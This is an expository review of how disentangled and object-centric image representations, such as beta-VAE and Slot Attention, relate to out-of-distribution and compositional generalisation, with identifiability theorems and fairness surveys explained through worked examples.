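# Out-of-distribution generalisation of disentangled and object-centric representations

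## Disentangled representations, object slots and kinds of distribution shift

A neural network that processes images turns the pixels into a shorter list of numbers, called a representation or code, and computes its answer from that list. A disentangled representation gives each property of the scene, such as colour or size, its own part of the code. An object-centric representation gives each object its own vector. Researchers study how networks can learn these codes without detailed labels, and whether the codes help them handle images unlike their training data, which is called out-of-distribution generalisation.

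Suppose a scene contains a red cube on the left and a blue ball on the right. An entangled representation might store it as twenty numbers, each of which depends a little on everything in view, so changing the cube's colour to green changes all twenty. A disentangled representation has one number for the cube's colour, another for its position, and further numbers for the ball, so the same change affects only the number for the cube's colour. An object-centric representation is a set of two vectors, called slots, with one describing the cube and the other describing the ball. Changing the cube's colour changes the cube's slot, perhaps every number in it, but leaves the ball's slot the same.

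A flat disentangled code is poorly suited to scenes where the number of objects varies. Dittadi (2023), in the doctoral thesis *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations*, gives the example of a robot arena built for one cube. If a second object is added, either the code stops being disentangled or it needs new dimensions. A flat vector also imposes an order on the objects, even though they have no natural order in the scene. A set of slots is unordered and can grow as objects are added.

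Both designs separate a scene into parts in the hope that a model can then handle new arrangements of those parts without new data. A model that has seen red things and balls, for example, should cope with its first red ball. This is appealing partly because training sets can't cover every combination. In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) point out that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of properties, so covering them all soon becomes impossible. The robot images that Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020) produced for *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* have seven properties with 172 possible values between them, which yield about 1.5 billion feasible scenes. Learning 172 values is a far smaller task than learning 1.5 billion scenes,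 but it is still unsettled whether separating the parts makes this possible. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) describes the link as unclear, with particular difficulty where properties interact. Rotation and shape interact, for example, because turning a cube changes how it looks, while turning a plain ball does not.

### Factors, encoders and downstream models

A factor of variation is one of the independently adjustable properties that determine an image. *Disentangled Representation Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) lists six for Shapes3D, a standard set of computer-drawn images: object size, object shape, object colour, wall colour, floor colour and viewing angle. In the usual formalism, an unknown process g renders the factors v into an image, x = g(v). An encoder maps the image x to a code z. A decoder maps the code back to an image and is used mainly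 in training, because if it can rebuild the image, the code has kept what matters. A downstream model predicts something from the code, such as the position of a cube, usually while the encoder stays frozen.

The field has no agreed definition of disentanglement. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) use a strict definition, which requires a one-to-one match between factors and coordinates (or groups of coordinates) of the code. Dittadi uses a looser one, in which each coordinate may reflect only one factor but a factor may spread over several coordinates.

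### The beta-VAE objective

Most methods for learning disentangled codes start from the variational autoencoder, or VAE, an encoder and decoder that train together. For each code dimension the encoder outputs a mean and a variance, which describe a bell curve. Training draws a sample from each curve, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from the samples. The beta-VAE, which Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017, maximises this quantity for each image x:

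E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

Here q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution over codes for this image, and p(x|z) is the decoder's distribution over images for a given code. The prior p(z) is usually a standard normal distribution in each dimension, independent of the others. The first term is an average over codes drawn from q(z|x) and rewards faithful reconstruction. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's output for this image lies from the prior. For a single dimension with mean μ and variance σ², it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). This is zero only when μ = 0 and σ² = 1, and a dimension that takes those values for every image carries no information about any of them. Encoding information about the images therefore increases the second term, and β sets how heavily that increase is penalised. With β = 1, the formula is the ordinary VAE objective.

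Averaged over a dataset, the penalty on information splits into the information that the code carries about the image, the statistical dependence among the code dimensions (their total correlation), and the distance of each dimension from the prior. Chen and colleagues argued in 2018 that penalising the dependence produces disentanglement. But a higher β penalises all three parts, so reconstruction suffers, and Dittadi notes that the gain in disentanglement varies a good deal between datasets. The model also loses some details before others. If the background and a small cube can each take the same set of colours, both colours take the same amount of information to encode, but the background fills far more pixels, so a model under a strong penalty will drop the cube's colour first.

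### The DCI score

To check whether a code is disentangled, researchers need images whose true factors they know. A common measure is the DCI score, named after disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, which Eastwood and Williams defined in 2018. Many papers, including Dittadi's thesis, use "DCI score" to mean only the disentanglement part.

*DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the calculation. For each factor, the researcher trains a predictor, such as a random forest, to read that factor off the code, and records how much each code dimension contributed. These contributions form a table with a row for each dimension and a column for each factor, scaled so that every column adds up to one. The researcher then rescales each row to add up to one and computes its entropy, which measures how evenly the importance is spread, in units that make the maximum 1.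 The dimension's score is one minus this entropy. A dimension that helps to predict only one factor scores 1, and one that helps equally with all of them scores 0. The final score is an average over dimensions, weighted by each one's share of the total importance, so dimensions that contribute little to the predictions hardly count. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) used 10,000 labelled points to train the predictors and 5,000 to test them.

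The score drops sharply even when each dimension captures only a little of a second factor. With two factors and two dimensions, suppose the first dimension has importance 0.9 for colour and 0.1 for shape, and the second has the reverse. The code looks nearly disentangled, but it scores only 0.53. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) criticises this sort of behaviour, arguing that a dimension should score high if it reflects one factor well and all the others equally poorly, but that the evenly spread remainder raises the entropy and so lowers the score. In the paper's constructed example, a code that should count as disentangled scores 0.6.

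A code with a low disentanglement score can also be useful. Eastwood and colleagues consider a code that mixes the true factors linearly, so that every dimension holds the same amount of information about every factor. A linear predictor recovers all the factors perfectly from this code, but its disentanglement score is 0. A high score describes the code only on the kind of images used to calculate it. Schott and colleagues point out that mathematical guarantees of disentanglement likewise hold for the training distribution and may fail on any other.

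### Weak supervision by image pairs

A 2019 theorem, discussed in the next section, shows that a disentangled code cannot be learned from unlabelled single images without further assumptions. Locatello and colleagues supply the missing information through weak supervision, using pairs of images that share some factors and differ in others, such as two nearby video frames between which a robot arm bends one joint. Neither the factors nor which of them changed is labelled.

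For each of the two images, the encoder outputs a bell curve for every code dimension. The algorithm measures how far apart the two curves are in each dimension and sets a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest distances. It treats dimensions below the threshold as shared and replaces both curves in each with their average. The decoder must then reconstruct two different images from codes with identical curves in the shared dimensions, so the remaining dimensions have to encode the differences between the images. Otherwise, the loss is the beta-VAE objective, summed over the two images.

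Locatello and colleagues proved that knowing how many factors changed between paired images, without knowing which, is enough to separate the factors. The proof assumes unlimited data, continuous factors, a smoothly invertible rendering process and pairs varied enough to isolate every factor. Dittadi observes that in the original experiments at least half of the training pairs differed in a single factor, even when the nominal number was higher. On the robot images, pairs with exactly one changed factor often gave perfect separation, but pairs with two changed factors gave dramatically worse results. The method needs no labels, but in practice it seems to need many pairs that differ in a single factor, and ordinary video rarely changes one thing at a time.

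### Slot Attention

*Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced the mechanism that many later slot models use. A convolutional network turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, one for each patch, with position information added. The Slot Attention module then draws all its starting slots at random from the same normal distribution, so no slot is initially tied to any particular object.

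Each round begins with a match score between every slot and every patch. For each patch separately, a softmax then converts the slots' scores into positive weights that add up to one. The slots therefore compete for each patch, because one slot's weight can rise only if another's falls. If one slot scores 2 on a patch of the red cube and the only other slot scores 0, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. Each slot then takes an average of the patch features, weighted by its shares, and a small recurrent network uses that average to update the slot. The slot with the larger weight on the cube now resembles the cube more closely, so its weight there tends to increase in the next round. Training uses three rounds. *When Slots Compete* (2026) likens the procedure to a learned, soft version of k-means clustering, with the slots as cluster centres.

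Reconstruction supplies the training signal. The decoder takes one slot at a time and produces a colour image together with a mask. A second softmax across the slots turns the masks into shares of each pixel, and the final picture is the sum of the separate images weighted by those shares. In the unsupervised version the loss is simply the squared error between this picture and the original. No label marks where an object begins or ends; the division into objects emerges because each slot has limited room and has to be decodable alone. (Contrastive world models drop the decoder and learn by telling the true next state from false ones.)

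All slots pass through the same weights, so any slot can hold any object, and the number of slots can change after training. Locatello and colleagues trained a model with seven slots on scenes of at most six objects from CLEVR, a dataset of rendered scenes of simple solids. When run with eleven slots, the model still segmented scenes of up to ten objects well.

The design does not separate the properties inside a slot. Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, require only that a slot contain useful information about its object, in any format, because disentanglement is hard to achieve even with a single object. The slot structure therefore gives reason to expect a model to handle more objects or new groupings of them, but no comparable reason to expect it to handle a new combination of properties in one object, such as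 the first blue cube it encounters.

### Kinds of shift on one grid

A distribution shift is a difference between the training images and the test images. Published studies use the word "generalisation" for coping with very different shifts, which a small grid of fifteen cells helps to distinguish. The rows are the shapes cube, ball and cone, and the columns are the colours red, orange, yellow, green and blue, in the order of the spectrum.

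| Shift | Training images | Test image |
|---|---|---|
| One missing cell | Every cell except blue cubes | A blue cube |
| Missing block | No cubes or balls in green or blue; green and blue cones remain | A green ball |
| Interpolation | No yellow objects | A yellow cube |
| Extrapolation | No blue objects | A blue cube |
| New kind of property | All fifteen cells, plain surfaces only | A red cube with stripes |
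| Changed scene | All fifteen cells, a few objects in clear view | Ten objects, or a grey square in front of them |

A blue cube is the test image for both a missing cell and extrapolation, and the two cases differ in whether training included other blue things. With a missing cell or block, training included every shape and every colour, and only the pairing is new. In interpolation, the test uses a new value inside the range seen in training, and in extrapolation, a new value outside it. Both terms apply only to factors whose values have an order, which excludes shape, since no shape lies between a cube and a ball. Schott and colleagues built tests of all these types. For composition, they removed a corner of the full grid of factors. For example, training might have small hearts and large squares, while the test has large hearts and small squares. For interpolation, they left regular gaps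 in a factor's range, and for extrapolation, they trained on small and medium objects and tested on large ones.

With more than two factors, "a new combination" becomes ambiguous. Suppose the grid also varies size, and the test image is a small blue cube. If training included large blue cubes, small red cubes and small blue balls, the test image shares two of its three values with its nearest neighbours in training. A model that has fused size and shape into a single unit, "small cube", can still succeed because it was trained on small cubes in other colours. If training instead excluded all blue cubes, small cubes and small blue objects, the nearest neighbours would share only one value, and the fused model would have no examples of small cubes to draw on.

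In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) used this count of shared values to measure the difficulty of a test. They trained more than 5,000 supervised vision models, keeping the number of images and of combinations fixed. Accuracy mostly rose with the number of shared values. Nearly all models were perfect without a shift, but all failed when the test values were absent from training. Earlier studies tested at different levels of difficulty, with Schott and colleagues at the easier end, so their scores are not directly comparable with those from harder tests.

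The last two rows of the table apply mostly to slot models. Dittadi and colleagues gave one object in a scene a new colour, texture or shape, and in separate tests covered part of the scene with a grey square, cropped it or added objects. When only one object changes, its slot may become inaccurate, but the slots of the other objects should not. Cropping or covering the scene can affect several objects at once, so the same prediction can't be made.

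### Which part of the system is out of distribution

The encoder and the downstream model often train on different images, so a test image can be out of distribution for one but not the other. Dittadi and colleagues distinguish the cases with a colour example in their work on robot images. The encoder trains on unlabelled images of red and blue objects. The downstream model then trains only on the codes of red objects, to predict a property such as position. If the test object is blue, only the downstream model is out of distribution. If it is green, both are.

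Disentanglement helps with the blue object because the encoder has already learned to represent blue. The new colour changes the colour dimension but not the position dimensions, so a predictor that relies on position is unaffected. In an entangled code, the same change alters every dimension, and the predictor receives inputs unlike any in its training. Even with a disentangled code, the predictor may still respond to colour, because colour never varied during its training and it therefore never learned to ignore that dimension. A decision tree cannot split on a constant feature, but a neural network may have left some weight on it.

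The argument's premise fails for the green object, because neither training nor a perfect DCI score on red and blue images constrains how the encoder responds to green. The position dimensions may change along with the colour dimension, or the encoder may represent green as the nearest colour it saw in training.

Studies of disentangled representations differ in whether the encoder sees the shifted data during training. Locatello and colleagues, working with image pairs, trained the encoders on the entire dataset and applied the shift only to the downstream task. Schott and colleagues trained both the encoder and the predictor on the training portion alone, so the withheld images were new to both. A good result from the first design is therefore compatible with a poor one from the second.

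## What can be proved about recombining known factors

A proof that a model generalises to new combinations of known factors must show that training on the available images separates the factors, and that the model still separates them in combinations absent from those images. These two steps need different assumptions, and several well-known guarantees cover only the first.

### Why unlabelled images leave the code undetermined

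Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that an algorithm cannot identify the underlying factors from images alone without further assumptions. If the images arise from two or more independent factors z, there are infinitely many invertible functions h for which h(z) has the same distribution as z, although every coordinate of h(z) depends on every factor. An algorithm that receives only the images cannot tell whether z or h(z) generated them, and a code that is disentangled with respect to z is entangled with respect to h(z).

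A two-dimensional Gaussian is the simplest illustration. Suppose a ball's position z₁ and its colour z₂ are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. Plotted against each other, they form a round cloud of points. Rotating the cloud by 45 degrees gives two new coordinates:

u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

Rotation leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so u₁ and u₂ are also independent standard normal variables. But changing only the colour now changes both coordinates. A decoder that rotates the code back before drawing the ball will produce the same images with the same frequencies. Any angle that is not a multiple of 90 degrees also works. The theorem also covers distributions that change under rotation, such as a uniform distribution on a square, but h then has to be a more complicated function.

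Disentanglement may still be achievable in practice because, as Locatello and colleagues point out, real images may have structure that a learning method can exploit. The method then needs a built-in preference for some codes over others, and that preference must suit the process that generated the data.

### How image pairs remove the ambiguity

The same example shows how weak supervision by image pairs helps. Suppose the ball moves without changing colour, so that z goes from (0, 0.5) to (1, 0.5) and only the first coordinate changes. In the rotated code, the same pair is (−0.35, 0.35) and (0.35, 1.06), so both coordinates change. A model that must represent every such pair as a change in a single coordinate therefore cannot use the rotated code.

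Locatello and colleagues' 2020 theorem generalises this argument to any model that changes the right number of coordinates in each pair and exactly reproduces the distribution of training pairs. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) had already built a framework for analysing such guarantees in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, but their result relies on annotations that group the images.

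Both results assume that the model matches the training distribution, but two models that match it equally well can still differ on other images. The 2020 theorem also assumes that the factors are independent, so any two values that occur separately also occur together. A training set with blue balls and red cubes but no blue cubes violates that assumption, so the theorem gives no guarantee for withheld combinations, even if the pairs are ideal.

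### Three observed cells and a missing fourth

Generalisation to a new combination can fail even when the representation is perfect. For example, suppose two lamps, A and B, light a room, and the brightness of one pixel in an image of the room depends on which lamps are on. The training images cover three of the four possible on/off combinations.

| | Lamp B off | Lamp B on |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp A off | 10 | 30 |
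| Lamp A on | 40 | ? |

If the brightness is a sum of one term per lamp, the fourth value follows from the other three. Lamp A adds 30 to the background of 10 and lamp B adds 20, so the pixel has brightness 60 when both are on. Repeating the calculation for every pixel gives the missing image.

Now suppose the lamps can interact. Let a and b equal 1 when the respective lamp is on and 0 when it is off, and let the brightness be

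x = 10 + 30a + 20b + k·ab

The product ab is zero in all three observed cells, so k has no effect on any training image. If the lamps share a weak power supply and dim when used together, k might be −20, which would make the fourth value 40. More images of the same three settings would not help determine k.

The parts might also combine by multiplication. Lamp A would then quadruple the brightness and lamp B would triple it, giving a fourth value of 120. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) relates this kind of problem to matrix completion, which fills in the missing entries of a table by assuming the table has a simple structure. The paper also cites analyses of how extrapolation fails when such structural conditions do not hold. In the lamp example, the values 60, 40 and 120 all fit the training data perfectly, so choosing between them requires an assumption about structure.

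The code here is (a, b), which is fully disentangled, so the uncertainty is in the decoder. In *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023) likewise conclude from their mathematical analysis that disentanglement does not ensure extrapolation unless one also restricts the decoder.

Trained networks can fail in this way too. In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder to draw a blurred spot from its x and y coordinates, which were supplied through separate input units. The training images left out every position in a central region, although each x and each y from that region appeared in other positions. When given a central position, the network drew several spots, roughly an overlay of training images that shared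 one of the two coordinates. It generalised well only after the researchers changed its architecture or training data to make it render each coordinate separately in pixel space.

A sum of one term for x and one for y would not solve this task either. As in the lamp example, it would build the new image by adding two training images and subtracting a third, which leaves two bright spots and a dark one. The sum fails because a spot's two coordinates jointly determine which pixels light up. But two objects that are far apart occupy separate pixels, so the image is close to a sum of one image per object. This is why the proofs for images mostly use one term per object rather than one per property.

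Properties can combine additively in an encoder's output even if they do not do so in pixels. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) considers two factors with n values each and an encoder whose output is a sum of one vector per factor value. If these vectors are sufficiently independent, a linear classifier trained on two combinations per value can handle all the others. With ten values per factor, that means training on 20 combinations and generalising to the remaining 80. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) argues the converse, that such structure is necessary for this kind of generalisation. The first result assumes that the encoder's output remains additive on unseen combinations, which may not be true in practice.

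### A known rule for combining objects

Interactions between objects cause less difficulty when the model already contains the rule that governs them. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, write the image as

f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K))

Each function φ_k draws one component from its own factors, and C combines the drawings. For two sprites (flat shapes), C might paste the first over the second. The researchers proved that a model with the correct C will be right on every combination if it fits the training images exactly and those images satisfy two main conditions. The images must include every configuration of each component and reveal enough to reconstruct each component's drawing. If one sprite can hide another, every pixel of the rear sprite in each configuration must be visible in at least one training image. The proof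 also needs one known starting point, which the experiments did not require.

Wiedemer and colleagues tested this on images of two sprites. In most training images, one sprite varied freely while the other stayed in a standard configuration. An ordinary network had an R² of 0.95 on familiar combinations but −0.50 over the full range, which is worse than always predicting the average image. A network with the combination rule built in had an R² of 0.96 on familiar combinations and 0.95 over the full range. When the researchers removed a range of positions from training, this network's errors rose in exactly that range. In another test, the two sprites were always so close in position that part of the rear one was never visible, and the R² over the full range fell to 0.59.

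One variant generalised well despite violating the visibility condition, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The bigger restriction is that the networks received the true factors of every training image. The theorem covers generating an image from its true factors, but not inferring those factors from an image.

### Object-centric autoencoders

Without the true factors, a model has to discover the objects as well as recombine them. An additive decoder can help with both. It draws each slot separately and adds up the results:

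f(z) = f₁(z₁) + … + f_K(z_K)

Lachapelle and colleagues proved that if the true images have this form, an additive autoencoder that reconstructs the training images perfectly will separate the objects. The factors need not be independent, but the images must depend on them in a sufficiently nonlinear way, and the training configurations must form a connected region. With two disconnected regions, one slot could describe the left ball in the first region and the right ball in the second. Under these conditions, the decoder is also correct on every recombination of slot values from training.

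Their experiment is a continuous version of the three-cell example. Two balls move up and down, but the training images never show both in the upper half. On the withheld images, the score for recovering the balls' heights was 89.5 out of 100 with an additive decoder and 73.7 with an ordinary one.

This theorem guarantees that the decoder can render the new scene, but not that the encoder can encode it correctly. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues, 2023) extends the guarantee to the full autoencoder. The proof assumes that each pixel depends locally on at most one object, that pixels of the same object share information, and that rendering is smoothly invertible. The training set must include every configuration of each object, though not every combination, and the region it covers must be convex. The learned decoder must be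 additive and keep each pixel dependent on one slot at a time.

The encoder can still fail because ordinary training teaches it to invert the decoder only on the training images. Given a new combination, it may output the wrong code even though a correct code exists and the decoder would draw it properly. A compositional consistency loss addresses this by creating new combinations from old ones. The method encodes two training images and assembles a new code z′ by taking each slot at random from one or the other. The decoder draws z′ as an image, which the encoder then has to turn back into z′. With ĝ for the encoder and f̂ for the decoder, the loss is

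E ‖ĝ(f̂(z′)) − z′‖²

Slots have no fixed order, so the method first matches the recovered slots to the original ones. If both this loss and the reconstruction loss reach zero, the theorem guarantees correct slots for all combinations.

Wiedemer and colleagues tested the result on images of two non-overlapping sprites against a black background. They trained on only a diagonal strip of the possible combinations. They modified Slot Attention in stages. Its usual decoder is not additive, because the softmax over masks makes each slot's share of a pixel depend on the other slots. They first replaced the softmax with a separate sigmoid for each slot, then added the consistency loss, and finally replaced the random starting slots with fixed ones.

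| Model | Recovery of object properties, unseen combinations (R²) | Reconstruction, unseen combinations (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Slot Attention | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| With additive decoder | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| With consistency loss as well | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| With fixed starting slots as well | 0.94 | 0.92 |

All four versions scored 0.99 on familiar combinations. The additive decoder alone made almost no difference to the full model, as one would expect if the encoder was the main obstacle. The consistency loss gave the largest gain in recovering the objects' properties. No version combined the consistency loss with the standard decoder, so it is unclear how much the additive decoder contributed to the later gains.

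The theorem requires every configuration of an individual object to occur in training, so it does not cover an object with a new combination of properties, such as a blue cube when training included no blue cubes.

### Proofs that allow objects to interact

Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, relaxed the requirement that the image be a sum of separate objects. Their main assumption is that parts of the same object interact in more complex ways than parts of different objects. They measure complexity by the derivatives of the rendering function. With interactions of order n or lower between slots, the image takes the form

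f(z) = Σ_k f_k(z_k) + Σ_{|α| ≤ n} c_α z^α

The first sum renders each slot separately, using functions of any complexity. The second is a polynomial of degree at most n that can mix factors from different slots. At n = 1 the decoder is additive, and at n = 2 it can also include products of two factors. The researchers proved both separation and recombination for n up to 2, and conjectured that the results hold for higher n.

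This theorem can handle the kind of product that made the fourth cell unpredictable in the three-cell example, because it assumes continuous factors and training data that fill a region. Suppose the lamps have dimmers, so that a and b can take any value from 0 to 1, and training excludes only settings where both exceed 0.5. At a = b = 0.4, the brightness would be 30 without interaction and is 26.8 with k = −20. The training images therefore determine k, and the formula correctly predicts a brightness of 40 with both lamps fully on. But if the power supply failed only when both dimmers exceeded 0.5, the training images would not show it. The theorem excludes such cases by requiring the same polynomial to hold everywhere.

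The experiments in *Interaction Asymmetry* measured whether the model separated objects, and did not test recombination. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) relates the theorem to a finding that image generators with continuous training objectives produced unseen combinations of factors, while one with a discrete objective did not. The paper notes that the proof depends on continuous factors and differentiable decoders. The theorem may therefore explain the finding, although it was not written for training objectives.

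*Learning by Analogy* (2025) allows factors to interact in more complex ways, as long as the relevant ones have occurred together. It assumes that an image arises through a hierarchy of intermediate variables, each of which depends on a limited set of others, called its parents. A new combination is covered if, for every variable, the parents' possible values lie within the range they had under some training combination. Suppose a shadow's outline depends on the shape of an object and the direction of the light, but not on the colour of the floor. If that shape and light direction occurred together in training, they can be combined with a new floor colour, provided the other parts of the image meet the same condition. The two-lamp example doesn't meet it, because the pixel depends on both lamps and no training image has both on.

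These proofs leave the problem of the encoder unsolved. In *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) examined whether an encoder can be constrained directly, as a decoder can. A designer knows where a decoder's constraint has to hold, because the decoder's unseen inputs are recombinations of known slot values, but does not know what region of pixel space an encoder's unseen images occupy.

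The paper makes this precise for images with at least as many pixel values as the cube of the number of factors. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values, enough for up to 23 factors. For such images, the first and second derivatives of a correct encoder can take almost any values at a given point. Useful structure remains only along the directions in which real images vary, and these are unknown for unseen combinations. Constraining the encoder directly is therefore generally infeasible, although an encoder could still learn the right function from enough data.

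Brady and colleagues instead use the decoder in two ways. In search, which runs at test time, an optimiser adjusts the encoder's first guess at the code until the decoder's output matches the image. In replay, the encoder is trained further on new combinations generated by the decoder, as with the consistency loss. They tested both on computer-generated images of animals in various settings. Encoders trained from scratch correctly identified at most about 8% of scenes with unseen pairings of animal and background, and replay followed by search raised accuracy substantially. Replay could not be used for unseen pairings of animal and texture, because texture had no slot of its own to exchange, but search still helped.

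### Which assumptions real images break

Occlusion is the most obvious problem, and Lachapelle and colleagues acknowledge that additive decoders cannot model it. If a cube alone gives a pixel brightness 80 and a ball alone gives it 50, an additive decoder produces 130 when the ball covers the cube, while a camera records 50. Allowing polynomial interactions does not fully solve the problem. As the ball moves, a pixel on the cube stays the same until the ball's edge reaches it and then changes abruptly. No polynomial in the ball's position can do this, because a polynomial that is constant over a range is constant everywhere. Complete occlusion also makes rendering impossible to invert, because the image no longer contains the hidden object's colour.

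Shadows and reflections make a pixel depend on more than one object. Some of these effects fit the newer theorems. For example, a surface's brightness is roughly the product of two factors, the strength of the light and the share of it that the surface reflects. But the edge of a moving shadow causes the same difficulty as the edge of a moving ball.

Contact creates a different difficulty. Two solid objects cannot occupy the same place, so some recombinations of their positions are impossible even if each position is possible for either object. Lachapelle and colleagues therefore also assume that all recombinations are reasonable. Wiedemer and colleagues warn that randomly exchanging slots can also produce implausible training images for the consistency loss, for example by combining two backgrounds. Contact can also change the objects. A heavy ball dents the cushion beneath it, so the cushion's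 pixels depend on the ball even where the ball does not hide them.

Two identical objects also break the assumption of invertibility, because exchanging their codes leaves the image unchanged. The theorems require a perfect fit to the training distribution, which no trained network achieves. Wiedemer and colleagues leave it to future work to bound the error on new combinations in terms of the training error. A small training error therefore does not guarantee a small error on an unseen combination, even if the scene meets all the other assumptions.

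## Fairness and sample efficiency across thousands of trained models

No trained network meets all the conditions of the proofs, so only experiments can show whether disentangled codes are useful in practice. Comparing one disentangled model with one entangled model reveals little, because two training runs of the same method can produce very different codes. Locatello and colleagues therefore trained thousands of models for *Challenging Common Assumptions*, and later studies reused this design.

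In such a survey, researchers train many encoders without labels, varying the method, the strength of its penalty and the random seed. They use the true factors to give each encoder a disentanglement score, such as DCI. Then they train downstream models on the codes and check whether encoders with higher scores give better results. They usually measure this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if ranking the encoders by score and by downstream result gives the same order, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

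The 2018 survey covered six VAE-based methods, six penalty strengths and 50 seeds on each of seven datasets, for a total of 12,600 models. All had the same architecture and a ten-dimensional code. On average, method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the rest.

This spread is useful for a survey, which needs codes of every quality, but it is a problem for anyone who wants one good code. Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to pick out the disentangled runs without labels. But in the doctoral thesis *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, Locatello (2021) reports that labels for 0.01% to 0.5% of a dataset were enough to train and identify disentangled models.

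### Demographic parity and the unfairness score

Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019), in *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*, reused the 12,600 models to study fairness. They call the property to be predicted the target, y, and a property that should not influence the prediction the sensitive factor, s. Their criterion, demographic parity, requires the predictor to give each answer equally often for every value of the sensitive factor:

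p(ŷ = y | s = s₁) = p(ŷ = y | s = s₂) for all y, s₁ and s₂

Here ŷ is the prediction. If a system predicts whether people in photographs are smiling and sex is the sensitive factor, it must predict "smiling" equally often for women and men.

In this study, the encoder learned from unlabelled images and the predictor learned from labels for the target only. Neither had information about which factor was sensitive. Designers of general-purpose encoders can face a similar situation, since they may not know what later users will predict, or may lack sensitive data for privacy reasons. The target and the sensitive factor were also statistically independent, which is more favourable than most real data.

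The unfairness score measures how far a predictor departs from parity:

unfairness(ŷ) = (1/|S|) Σₛ TV( p(ŷ), p(ŷ | s) )

The sum runs over the |S| values of the sensitive factor. TV is the total variation distance, usually defined as half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For example, a predictor might classify objects as cubes or balls, with colour as the sensitive factor and equal numbers of red and blue objects. If it predicts "cube" for 60% of red objects and 40% of blue ones, it predicts "cube" for 50% overall. The distance between the predictions for red objects and the overall predictions is ½(|0.5 − 0.6| + |0.5 − 0.4|) = 0.1. The distance for blue objects is the same, so the unfairness is 0.1, or 10%. With two possible predictions and two equally common groups, the score is half the difference between the rates at which the groups receive a given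 prediction.

### How an optimal predictor can be unfair

Locatello and colleagues proved that even a perfect classifier can violate demographic parity when the target and the sensitive factor are independent. Here, a perfect classifier is one for which p(ŷ|x) = p(y|x), so it predicts each label with that label's true probability given the image x. Such a classifier can still be wrong when the image is ambiguous.

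The proof is a counterexample in which y and s are each 0 or 1 and the image is x = min(y, s). For example, suppose groups A and B are equally large, half of each group smiles, and a poor camera registers smiles only in group A. If the camera registers a smile, the person is smiling. If it doesn't, the person is equally likely to be an unsmiling member of A, a smiling member of B or an unsmiling member of B, so the probability of a smile is 1/3. The perfect classifier therefore predicts "smiling" for 1/3 of group B. In group A, it predicts "smiling" for the half whose smiles the camera registers and for 1/3 of the rest, or 2/3 in total. The unfairness is 1/6, or about 17%, even though both groups smile equally often.

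Disentanglement would not help here, because the camera has already lost the information about group B. Locatello and colleagues warn that in such cases there may be no prediction that is both good and fair, whatever the representation. Their argument for disentanglement applies to images that contain both factors. A predictor can ignore a sensitive factor that has its own dimensions, whereas an imperfect predictor using an entangled representation is likely to make different errors for different groups.

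In this setting, the true answers are independent of the sensitive factor, so a predictor that was always right would satisfy parity. All unfairness therefore comes from errors. The results are harder to interpret because anything that makes a code easier to predict from will tend to reduce unfairness.

### Results of the fairness survey

Locatello and colleagues tested each of the 12,600 models on every pair of factors, with one as the target and the other as the sensitive factor. They trained more than 90,000 predictors, each a gradient-boosted tree model (a sum of many small decision trees) trained on 10,000 labelled examples. The images showed simple shapes, cars and toys, so properties such as colour or viewing angle stood in for attributes like sex or race.

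Unfairness varied widely between representations, reaching 15% to 25% for some of them on five of the seven datasets. Five of the six disentanglement scores were consistently associated with lower unfairness, DCI most strongly. The exception was Modularity, a score based on how much information each dimension shares with each factor.

More disentangled codes also gave more accurate predictions, so accuracy alone might have explained the association. To check this, the researchers compared each model with the five models closest to it in accuracy. They subtracted the average disentanglement score of those five from the model's own score, and did the same for unfairness. For example, a model with a DCI score of 0.6 and an unfairness of 5%, whose neighbours average 0.4 and 8%, has adjusted values of +0.2 and −3 percentage points. This means it is more disentangled and fairer than models of similar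 accuracy.

After this adjustment, the association was weaker but mostly remained. It disappeared for DCI and three other scores on SmallNORB, a set of images of toys, and for two further scores on Shapes3D. Disentanglement seems to have some connection with fairness beyond accuracy, but the connection is weaker and less consistent than it appeared before the adjustment. The adjustment used accuracy averaged over all factors, so two models with the same average could still differ in how well they predicted a particular target.

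A further experiment suggests that users may not need to measure disentanglement to choose a fair model. Locatello and colleagues repeatedly picked a dataset, a seed, a target and a sensitive factor at random, and chose the encoder that gave the most accurate predictor of the target. This predictor was fairer than a randomly chosen one 84.2% of the time. Unlike computing a DCI score, selecting by accuracy doesn't require labels for the sensitive factor.

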